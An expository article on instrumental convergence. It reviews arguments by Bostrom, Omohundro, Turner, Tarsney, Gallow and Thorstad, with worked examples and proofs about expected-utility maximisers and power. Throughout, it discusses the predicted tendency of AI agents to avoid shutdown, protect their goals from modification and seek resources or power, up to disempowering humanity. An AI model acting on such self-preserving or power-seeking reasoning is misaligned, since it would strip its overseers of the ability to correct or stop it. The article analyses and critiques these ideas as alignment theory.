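# Instrumental convergence without perfect rationality: expected utility, coherence theorems and how imperfect agents weigh likelihoods

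## Goals, means and the likelihood of success

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue the same means. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. The usual examples of convergent means are staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping options open. A machine that proves theorems and a machine that sells shoes both need electricity. Researchers discuss the claim mostly in connection with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because it could let them predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing its final goals, and because some of the predicted behaviour, such as resistance to shutdown, would be dangerous.

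Formal versions of the argument usually concern an idealised agent that always takes an option with the highest expected utility (roughly, the best average result, with each possible result weighted by its probability). People do not reliably choose this way, and it is an open question whether capable AI systems will. How much instrumental convergence relies on this idealisation depends partly on the exact claim being made.

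### Bostrom's definition and Omohundro's drives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls an instrumental value convergent if, in a wide range of situations and for a wide range of final goals, attaining it would raise the chances of the agent's goal "being realized". From this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values.

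Bostrom defines instrumental convergence in terms of the chances of achieving a goal, without a utility function or any requirement that the agent maximise anything. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he allows that even a superintelligent agent could lack full instrumental rationality in some domains. He does discuss maximising in a footnote, which describes an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. If that agent maximises expected utility, it will keep re-checking its paperclips, and gathering resources for the checks, for as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. This behaviour depends on maximising, since an agent content to be 99.9% sure would stop.

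Bostrom discusses five candidate instrumental goals. Self-preservation helps because an agent with a goal about the future can often help achieve it later if the agent still exists. Keeping its present final goals helps because a future self with different goals would work towards those instead. The other three are better thinking, better technology and more resources. All five have exceptions, and Bostrom gives several. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises. An agent with reliable advisers may have little need of its own intelligence, which takes resources to maintain. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently.

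Bostrom credits the underlying idea to Stephen Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present in sufficiently advanced AI systems unless someone explicitly counteracts them. It predicts that goal-seeking systems will model their own operation and improve themselves. They will clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and try to act roughly as economists say a rational agent would. Almost all of them will protect their utility functions from modification and their ways of measuring utility from corruption. They will also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. Bostrom keeps much of this list but drops the word "drive" because he thinks it suggests a psychological urge. He gives the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies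 even though nobody has a drive to do it.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions "most likely to accomplish that goal", whether engineers build it from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. His favourite example is a chess-playing robot, which has a reason to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced each drive to a conditional, such as that if your goal is good chess, and more resources would help you play better chess, then you should try to get more resources. He thinks the same reasoning covers committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria, though he excludes a few "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. These conditionals contain no utility function either. They describe what a system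 should do, and a committee or bacterium may not do it.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot has a parcel to deliver and a low battery. It can drive straight to the customer, which succeeds 70% of the time, or charge first. If it charges first, it has a 95% chance of reaching the charger and, from there, a 90% chance of delivering the parcel. Both steps must succeed, so charging first works 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the time.

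A *decision tree* is a diagram of such a situation. It normally has choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and chance nodes, where chance determines the branch with fixed probabilities. Tarsney (2025) uses this standard set-up to analyse convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Every branch ends in an *outcome*, a final result that the agent may care about. The robot's tree has one choice node (straight on, or charge first) and three chance nodes: the direct drive, the drive to the charger, and the drive from the charger to the customer.

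A *path* is a sequence of actions and events that leads from the present situation to an outcome. The robot has five.

| Path | Probability, given the robot's choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight on, battery lasts | 70% | Delivered |
| Drives straight on, battery dies | 30% | Not delivered |
| Reaches the charger, then the customer | 85.5% | Delivered |
| Reaches the charger, then fails on the way to the customer | 9.5% | Not delivered |
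| Never reaches the charger | 5% | Not delivered |

A *lottery* is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Driving straight on gives the robot a lottery with a 70% chance of delivery and a 30% chance of non-delivery, while charging first gives it a lottery with chances of 85.5% and 14.5%. A lottery leaves out the paths shown in the tree. Failing before the charger (5%) and failing after it (9.5%) are different paths, but both end in non-delivery, so their probabilities add up to 14.5%.

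*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. If delivery has utility 1 and non-delivery has utility 0, the expected utility of driving straight on is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.70, and that of charging first is 0.855. A *strict maximiser* always takes an option with the highest expected utility under one fixed utility function, so with these utilities it charges first.

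The utilities need not be 1 and 0. If p is the chance of delivery, d the utility of delivery and n the utility of non-delivery, then expected utility is pd + (1 − p)n, which equals n + p(d − n). Since d and n are the same for every option, expected utility rises only with p, as long as delivery is better than non-delivery. So where a goal can only succeed or fail, the option with the highest expected utility is also the one most likely to succeed, which may be why writers on the subject so readily treat the two as interchangeable.

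The option with the highest expected utility may not be the one most likely to succeed when a goal can be achieved to different degrees. Suppose that stopping to charge makes the parcel late, and that a late delivery has utility 0.8 where a prompt one has utility 1. With a 0.855 chance of delivery, charging first has an expected utility of 0.855 × 0.8 = 0.684, which is less than the 0.70 for driving straight on. A strict maximiser of expected utility therefore drives straight on, although the parcel is more likely to arrive if the agent charges first. The two options would be equal if a late delivery had a utility of 0.70 ÷ 0.855, or about 0.82. Bostrom's phrase about the chances of a goal "being realized" best fits goals that are either achieved or not. For a goal that an agent can achieve more or less well, someone has to specify what counts as realising it.

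In the example, charging is the instrumental step, because the robot doesn't value a full battery in itself. Charging is also a candidate for a convergent step, because it would still help if only the robot's goal changed, whether to fetching medicine, photographing a bridge on the other side of town, or getting as far away from people as it can. If the distances are similar, the probabilities are too, so charging improves the robot's chances by a similar amount for each goal.

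Charging first does not help with every goal or in every situation. A robot whose goal is to run its battery flat should avoid the charger, much like Omohundro's machine whose goal is to turn itself off. If roadworks cut the chance of reaching the charger below about 78% (0.70 ÷ 0.90), charging first makes delivery less likely than driving straight on. Bostrom's two "wide range" qualifications have to cover all such cases, and he does not say how wide either range must be.

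### Three questions about the charger

Discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate three questions: whether charging raises the robot's chance of success, whether the robot will charge, and whether it has to be a strict maximiser to do so.

Whether charging helps depends on batteries, roads and the goal, not on how the robot chooses. Even a robot that picked its route by tossing a coin would be more likely to deliver on the days when the coin sent it to the charger.

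Whether the robot will charge is a question about behaviour, and the answer can be no even where charging plainly helps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's definition at exactly this point. He gives the name Goal Realization to the claim that there are several values which would raise the chances of an agent's goal being achieved, across many goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such values. His example is money. It would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Agents have several goals at once, and they are not always willing to sacrifice the rest to one of them. (Thorstad adds that arguments for an AI catastrophe need something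 stronger than Goal Pursuit, namely that agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.)

Thorstad could be a strict maximiser and still be reluctant to rob banks if his utility function covers fairness as well as money. A strictly maximising robot might likewise leave the charger alone because it gives some weight to the fact that the charger belongs to somebody else. So even an ideal agent will not necessarily take an action that would help it achieve a goal, and making an agent more rational does not by itself change this.

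Another question is whether only a strict maximiser would charge. Thorstad notes, but sets aside, that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit treat agents as optimising their goals in roughly the expected-utility sense. Tarsney makes this assumption openly and calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption". It concerns instrumental rationality, that is, how an agent gets from its ends to its choices. He points out that it does not restrict what the agent wants, because an expected-utility maximiser can rank final outcomes in any order. The assumption is attractive because anyone given a decision tree and a utility function can work out which branch a strict maximiser will take, unless there is a tie.

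The robot does not have to be a strict maximiser to take the helpful step of charging. Suppose a fault makes it ignore its battery reading on one morning in ten and drive straight on. In the original version of the example, with no penalty for lateness, driving on has the lower expected utility, so this robot is not a strict maximiser. It still charges on the other nine mornings. The robot that values a late delivery at 0.8, by contrast, is a strict maximiser and never charges. A small fault is an easy case, and some departures from maximising are much bigger. But the example shows that strict maximising and taking the helpful step are different things, so an argument that an agent will do one is not automatically an argument that it will do the other.

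Coherence arguments came into the subject as a reason to think that capable agents will be strict maximisers anyway. An agent is *coherent* if its preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility, and a coherence argument tries to show that an incoherent agent will lose things that it values. Omohundro connected coherence to AI drives from the start. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improvement pushes systems towards an architecture from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics, and he derived four drives. In the 2008 talk, he said that any agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or else be open to exploitation. His simplest case is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, burning time and energy without getting anywhere better.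 He said that markets and natural selection act only against weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would look for all of its own weaknesses and remove them where that would not take too many resources. He then asked the audience to assume that all AIs want to be rational, and explained most of the remaining drives on that assumption. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), which still uses the chess robot as its example, presents the drives from the outset as subgoals that a rational system develops in order to maximise expected utility.

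Both Tarsney and Bostrom have doubts about this step. Tarsney considers whether he could justify his own assumption by arguing that optimisation processes will weed out agents prone to sure losses, but he is sceptical of that argument. Bostrom's doubt is narrower because it concerns only beliefs. If a person's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a clever bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that each look good to them but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom accepts this but denies that it gives agents any strong general reason to make all their beliefs consistent. Someone who never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or who refuses to bet, loses little by leaving a few inconsistencies in place and saves the effort of looking for them.

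## Instrumental convergence for strict expected-utility maximisers

If agents are strict maximisers, we can settle some questions about convergence mathematically. For a given set of options, we can vary the agent's utility function and calculate how often the same option has the highest expected utility. The answer depends on how we count utility functions and define power, and the main papers differ on both.

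### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). An agent moves between a finite number of states. In each state it picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. The model multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

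The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted, multiplied by that state's reward. This equals the expected discounted sum of rewards, which an optimal policy maximises. An agent that follows an optimal policy is therefore a strict expected-utility maximiser whose utility for a whole history is the discounted sum of the rewards along it.

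Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average optimal value there, taken over a range of reward functions. In symbols, the power of state s is

(1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, over which it has no control. The factor in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

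The main example has a start state with three exits. One leads to shutdown, which the agent can never leave, one leads left into a small room, and one leads right into a slightly better room. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has power 1/2, the average of one draw, because the agent collects the same reward for ever. In the right-hand room the agent can settle in whichever of two states it likes better, so its power there is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. In the left-hand room it can settle in only one state and can visit the other at most every second step, so its power there is about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

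These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If only shutdown carries a reward, for example, shutdown has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore count permutations, the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. If a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes going right strictly better, because the right-hand room contains a copy of everything the agent can do in the left-hand one. Each left-favouring permutation has its own right-favouring partner, so at least as many permutations favour going right, the choice with more options, as favour going left. The theorem uses "most" in this sense.

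The copying condition is hard to satisfy in realistic environments. Turner and colleagues have a more widely applicable result for agents that care only about long-run average reward. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay for ever. Shutdown is such a state, and no other state is reachable from it, so the agent avoids it for most permutations of the reward function. The agent likewise avoids dying at once in Pac-Man for most permutations, if the game's dynamics stay fixed and what counts as a good result varies. Turner and Tadepalli later strengthened the "at least half" bound in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In the two-room example, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the permutations of every reward function, because shutdown is only one of the four states where the agent could settle.

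The pairing argument needs only a retargetable decision procedure, one whose choice swaps when the rewards are swapped. It does not require expected utility maximisation, and the environment with two rooms involves no chance. Turner and colleagues do rely on linearity when they set aside policies that alternate between two states. The value of alternating is a weighted average of the values of staying in each state, so it can never exceed both. An agent that liked variety for its own sake might alternate, but no reward function over single states can express that preference.

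Two results in their appendices complicate the link between how much power an action gives the agent and how likely the action is to be optimal. In one environment, one action lets the agent reach three end states, while another lets it reach only two of those. The first action gives more power (3/4 against 2/3) but has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal, because it is a detour whenever the best end state is one that both actions can lead to.

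The other result concerns agents that cannot find the best policy. Someone buying a lottery ticket could pick the winning number, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define power relative to the best policy the agent knows. They describe a state with three possible successors, two of which can each be reached only by one specific action among a huge number. An optimal agent has more power there than at a state with two successors that are easy to find, but a learner that will never discover those two actions has less. So an imperfect agent that seeks power may head for different states than an optimal agent would.

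### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney drops rewards and discounting. His agents face finite decision trees like the delivery robot's, with at least three possible outcomes, and can have any utility function over those outcomes. After taking a branch, an agent can follow various strategies, including some that involve tossing a coin, and each strategy gives it a lottery. The branch's menu is the set of lotteries the agent can reach in this way.

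A randomly generated utility function, in his sense, comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric: exchanging utilities between outcomes gives a function that is exactly as likely.
- It is regular: every region of possible utility functions with some volume has some probability.
- It is almost surely non-uniform: the probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero.

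These conditions represent ignorance about what the agent wants, assuming only that it wants something. A random agent is a strict maximiser with such a utility function. It chooses at random when options tie, and it is certain that it will keep the same utilities and go on maximising them.

Tarsney's theorems assume expected-utility maximisation, which he regards as a substantive assumption and does not try to establish. He is sceptical of the coherence argument for it and refers readers to critical appraisals by Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales.

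He distinguishes three grades of convergence. Suppose some relation ranks branch A above branch B, and a random agent must choose between them. The relation is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose A as B, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose A, and absolutely convergent if it always chooses A with probability 1. These probability comparisons must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. He tests four definitions of power.

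| Definition | A gives more power than B if... | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A's menu contains all of B's menu and more | Strict, not absolute |
| Interiority | B's menu lies inside A's without touching its edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes on B's menu | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes on B's menu | Strict, not absolute |

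### Proofs for inclusion and interiority

Tarsney's Proposition 1 concerns inclusion. Suppose A's menu contains everything on B's menu and more.

1. Whatever lottery the agent would pick after B, it could also pick after A. The best lottery on A's menu is therefore at least as good as the best on B's, and the agent never strictly prefers B. *This line needs a fixed utility function*, because the agent has to rate the lotteries now as it will rate them when it comes to choose. It does not need linearity, since adding items to a menu cannot make the best item worse under any fixed ranking.
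2. Pick a lottery x that is on A's menu and not on B's. B's menu is a solid shape without dents, because the agent can mix any two strategies by tossing a coin. A flat surface can therefore separate x from B's menu.
3. Some utility function rates x above everything on B's menu. *This line needs linearity in probability.* Expected utility is a sum of probabilities times utilities, so lotteries with equal expected utility form flat surfaces, and every flat surface corresponds to some utility function.
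4. Let δ be the lead of x over the best lottery on B's menu. If every outcome's utility changes by less than δ/2, x stays ahead, because a weighted average cannot move further than the numbers that go into it. *This line also needs linearity.* The functions close to the original one fill a region with some volume, so by regularity there is a positive probability, q, that the agent strictly prefers A.
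5. Agents that strictly prefer A choose it, and the rest are indifferent and toss a coin. The probability of A is q + (1 − q)/2, or 1/2 + q/2, which is more than half.

The result has exceptions. Suppose the delivery robot reaches a fork where one road leads only to the first house, and the other leads to a junction from which it can reach either house. By symmetry, and ignoring exact ties, half of all random agents prefer the second house and take the road to the junction. The other half prefer the first house, don't care which road they take, and toss a coin. So 75% of agents go to the junction.

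Proposition 2 concerns interiority. Suppose B's menu lies wholly inside A's.

1. Let x be a lottery with the highest expected utility on B's menu. Because x lies inside A's menu, every lottery close enough to x is on A's menu too.
2. The lottery x gives every outcome some probability, since a lottery that ruled an outcome out would lie on the edge of the whole space of lotteries. The utility function is non-uniform, so some outcome is better than another. Move a small probability η from the worse outcome to the better one, and call the result y. If η is small enough, y is on A's menu.
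3. The expected utility of y exceeds that of x by η times the difference between the two outcomes' utilities. *The size of this gain needs linearity in probability.* That y is better at all requires only an agent that likes to see probability move from a worse outcome to a better one.
4. The agent can get y by choosing A and can get nothing better than x by choosing B, so it chooses A. *This line needs a fixed utility function*, since the agent must expect to pick y, or something at least as good, when it gets there. Non-uniform functions have probability 1, so the convergence is absolute.

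Linearity matters more when pursuing power is risky. Suppose that choosing branch A carries a probability p of some bad outcome, while B is certain. Let a and b be the best expected utilities on the two menus, and w the utility of the bad outcome. A strict maximiser takes the risk if (1 − p)a + pw is greater than b, that is, if p is below (a − b)/(a − w). If a is 0.8, b is 0.7 and w is 0, it accepts any risk below 12.5%. Under interiority a is always greater than b, so the agent will accept the risk if it is small enough. An agent that gave unlikely disasters extra weight would have a different threshold.

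### Survival, information and the charge of triviality

Tarsney thinks that these definitions cover several items on the traditional lists. A destroyed agent has only one lottery on its menu, the result of never acting again. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least that option and usually more. Money, energy and computing power can expand a menu in every direction, although he admits that assuming they help with every goal is a considerable idealisation.

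Information works in a similar way. Suppose the robot can make its delivery by a bridge, which has a 60% chance of being open, or by a longer road, which works 70% of the time. The bridge route always works if the bridge is open and never if it is closed. Without further information, the robot takes the longer road. If it can first check the bridge for free, it takes the bridge when it is open and the longer road otherwise, which works 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 88% of the time. It could still ignore what it learned and keep its 70% chance, so the free check removes none of its options. This is closely related to Good's theorem, the result that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser, though it can for agents that choose in other ways.

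These results may look trivial. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that if "power" means being able to pursue one's ends effectively at no cost, then power is obviously useful. Birthday candles would also be useful if they cost nothing, but it doesn't follow that superintelligent machines will carry them. Tarsney replies that his propositions are elementary but not uninteresting. They imply that agents will sometimes accept costs and risks to gain power, and his definitions of power, unlike the one Gallow has in mind, don't mention the agent's own ends.

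That answers the charge of tautology, but the argument's scope is limited, as Tarsney stresses. Inclusion and interiority hold only if the agent gives up nothing, and real choices nearly always involve giving something up. When the delivery robot stops to charge, it loses the option of delivering promptly, so inclusion fails.

### Relabelled outcomes

The permuted definitions allow for some trade-offs of this kind. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to count control over one outcome as more power than the same control over another. Tarsney therefore lets the observer relabel the outcomes on B's menu before comparing it with A's. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer a menu to its relabelled version as the reverse. So if A's menu contains the relabelled version of B's, the agent is at least as likely to choose A as B. This result, Proposition 3,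 gives weak convergence.

It doesn't give strict convergence. In Tarsney's counterexample, B offers a single lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3. A offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns B's lottery into one of A's, so A gives more power. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses B and every agent with the opposite preference chooses A, so A's extra lottery never changes anyone's choice between A and B.

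Proposition 4 restores strict convergence by requiring the twin to lie inside A's menu. As a utility function that favours B over its twin changes gradually into one that favours the twin, the agent is at some point indifferent between them. At that point it strictly prefers A to both, because A's menu extends beyond the twin in every direction. Just before that point, agents still prefer B to the twin but already prefer A to B. These agents make preferring A more common than preferring B, when the two would otherwise be equally common. The argument relies on expected utility changing smoothly with the utilities.

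The convergence is still not absolute. Tarsney's example, in which A offers a choice between two sure outcomes, doesn't work on his own definition, because with four outcomes that menu is a line and has no interior. In a case that does work, B gives an 80% chance of the first house, 10% of the second and 10% of a lost parcel, while A offers every lottery with at least a 70% chance of the second house. Swapping the labels of the two houses puts B's lottery inside A's menu. But a robot that cares only about the first house chooses B, because A gives at most a 30% chance of that house.

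### Why power gives no complete ranking

Many pairs of branches remain unranked under all four definitions. Proposition 5 shows that no relation that ranks every pair of branches can be weakly convergent and also strictly convergent wherever it ranks one branch above another. This rules out a single number that measures the power of any branch, such as the agent's greatest possible chance of bringing about an event, averaged over all events.

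Tarsney's proof compares two kinds of control, a veto and a boost. With four outcomes, a veto lets the agent eliminate one and leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the others. A boost lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with utility 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. Nearly all random agents therefore choose the veto if nearly all are easy to please, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. Both distributions can satisfy Tarsney's three conditions. So an observer who doesn't know which outcomes an agent likes can't predict which kind of control it will want without also knowing how its utilities are spread out, which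 depends on the process that produced the agent.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. Its menu contains every lottery, including veto and boost, and therefore every other menu, so no strict maximiser can do better, whatever it wants. Absolute power is an idealisation, but expected utility varies smoothly with the menu, so being able to bring about nearly anything with near certainty is nearly as attractive.

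How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on what it already has. Suppose that gaining absolute power brings the best outcome, with utility 1, and that a failed attempt brings the worst, with utility 0. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.5 makes the attempt if its chance of success is above 50%, while one whose prospects are worth 0.95 needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most informative about systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may tell us little about systems in a crowded world where nobody can get close to such power and trying means giving up a lot.

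### Gallow's randomly sampled desires

Gallow asks a similar question about Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent, and reaches a more sceptical answer. He represents her desires by assigning a number to each way the world might turn out, and he draws these numbers at random. Each number has the same expected value, is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it, and is independent of the others. Sia then maximises expected utility.

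In a one-off choice between two acts, this model shows no convergence. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent, symmetric quantities, so it is also symmetric, and Sia is equally likely to prefer either act. With three or more acts, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Because expected utility is linear in probability, an act's expected utility then has standard deviation σ × √(the sum of the squared probabilities of its worlds). This is σ for an act with one certain result and σ/2 for an act with four equally likely results, because averaging over many results pulls the total towards the middle. Acts with a wider spread come top more often, and also bottom more often, and Sia chooses whichever act comes top.

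The bias is modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also proves that with n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1), so with three acts none falls below 25%. He doesn't see why gathering resources or improving one's own mind would leave less to chance, since the results of such changes are often hard to foresee.

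When Sia makes a sequence of choices, she also tends to wait for later options and to keep her present desires. Suppose she sees a new prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and the values she places on them are drawn independently from the same distribution, the first is her favourite with probability 1/5, so she waits with probability 4/5. Now suppose she can either keep her desires and later choose between two results, or change them in a way that commits her to a third. With independent draws, keeping her desires can lead to two of the three results, so she keeps them with probability 2/3. Gallow regards desire preservation as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

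The preference for later choices can look very unlike self-preservation. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. More possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so Sia is more likely to play. But even an act that a bias favours may remain improbable. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few will say either.

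Gallow and Tarsney disagree less about the mathematics than about how to describe outcomes. Gallow uses what he calls grand-world decisions, in which each outcome includes the act that led to it, because Sia might care about her acts themselves. If she loves calculating the digits of π, for example, she may not want to stop in order to conquer anything. But on this description "parcel delivered after charging" and "parcel delivered without charging" are different outcomes, so the menus of two branches never overlap and Tarsney's inclusion never applies. Gallow also treats the values of those two outcomes as independent, whereas a robot built to deliver parcels would presumably value them almost equally. The more an agent cares about results rather than the acts that produce them, the closer its choices come to Tarsney's simple cases. Tarsney's conditions do not require independence, but they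 also do not justify assuming that an agent has such a goal.

### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

Thorstad grants that power would raise the chances of achieving many goals (his Goal Realization) but doubts that agents will therefore pursue power (Goal Pursuit). He is mainly concerned with a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue certain values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not support this stronger claim.

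One of his complaints is that they address a different premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown helps to explain why people might fail to stop a dangerous system, but not why the system would want to disempower them. An agent that puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals need not want to disempower anyone, since its goal might be to save the whales. Turner and colleagues do suggest that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they offer this as a conjecture and say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. Tarsney leaves the same gap open. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could have any topping just by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza and nobody loses any. Power is at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer, so the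 inference from power-seeking to disempowerment needs a premise about conflict.

Thorstad uses the Dreamland example to challenge the method of counting. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, each consisting of a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Most permutations of the rewards then favour going to Dreamland, by the same reasoning that made the right-hand room attractive. So either engineers can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will do.

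The natural reply is that a sensible agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same. A delivery robot can't deliver anything from Dreamland, however many states it could reach there. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but says that it gives up the counting argument. He is right, because the reply relies on the robot's goal of delivering parcels outside Dreamland. Appealing to symmetry between outcomes doesn't help, because the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. The reply still allows a narrower claim, that agents with goals about the outside world usually have a reason to avoid both Dreamland and shutdown, regardless of how many states Dreamland contains.

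Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about what an agent will do by permuting its values. If an agent in the environment with two rooms gives shutdown a value of 3 and no other state more than 2, it will shut itself down. It would go right if the 3 were swapped with the value of a state in the right-hand room, but it acts on the values it actually has. The permuted values would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with them, and Thorstad doubts that this is generally so. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and listing more crimes he could commit against her does not make it more likely that he might have become a criminal. A superintelligent system with decent training data and some capacity for moral learning might likewise have good values for reasons unrelated to luck.

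Turner and colleagues concede that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, since designers try to specify good rewards, but they think it may be hard to specify rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real systems are close to random. He adds that a system might intrinsically dislike seeking power, as Thorstad dislikes robbing banks. If we knew nothing about a system's goals, a liking for power would be just as likely as a dislike of it, so the tendency towards power could survive on balance. Training is supposed to break that symmetry, and how reliably it does so is an empirical question about how AI systems acquire their goals.

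## What the representation theorems prove

Coherence arguments, the usual case for treating capable agents as strict maximisers, draw on *representation theorems*. A representation theorem proves that if preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, then a utility function, sometimes together with a probability function, can describe them.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known theorem of this kind in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries with known probabilities. Lotteries can be prizes in larger lotteries, so a *mixture* of X and Z gives the agent X with some probability p and Z with probability 1 − p. In a mixture, p is always more than 0 and less than 1. The theorem has four axioms:

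- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. A charity director breaks this axiom if she can't rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and doesn't find them equally good either.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z. A buyer breaks this axiom by preferring car B to car A for its speed, car C to car B for its safety, and car A to car C for its looks.
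- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to a mixture of Y and Z with the same probabilities. A robot breaks this axiom if it prefers delivering one parcel for certain to a 90% chance of delivering two, but prefers a 9% chance of delivering two to a 10% chance of delivering one.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z. A robot breaks this axiom if it would rather deliver late than accept any chance of injuring a pedestrian, however small, for the sake of delivering on time.

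Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson discuss the literacy and car cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). They report that many philosophers don't think rationality requires completeness. Some philosophers defend transitivity more firmly. John Broome, for example, argues that it is part of what "better" means.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility. No utility function fits the preferences of the robot that breaks independence. Let non-delivery have utility 0, one parcel utility a and two parcels utility b. The robot's first preference requires a to be greater than 0.9b. Its second requires 0.09b to be greater than 0.1a, and therefore 0.9b to be greater than a, which contradicts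 the first requirement.

It is easy to prove one half of the equivalence, that ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Expected utilities are numbers, so any two can be compared and the ranking never contains a cycle. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, shrinks the difference between their expected utilities but doesn't reverse it. Small enough changes in probability have small effects on expected utility.

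The other half is to build the utility function from the preferences. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We give Cardiff utility 1 and Amsterdam utility 0. Continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantees that some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The axioms also let us replace Bangkok with its equivalent gamble inside any larger lottery, a step that requires independence. A lottery with equal chances of Bangkok and Cardiff is therefore as good as a 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 = 7/8 chance of Cardiff and a 1/8 chance of Amsterdam. In this way, every lottery reduces to some chance of the best outcome and the remaining chance of the worst. The chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility on this scale,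 and the agent prefers a higher chance to a lower one.

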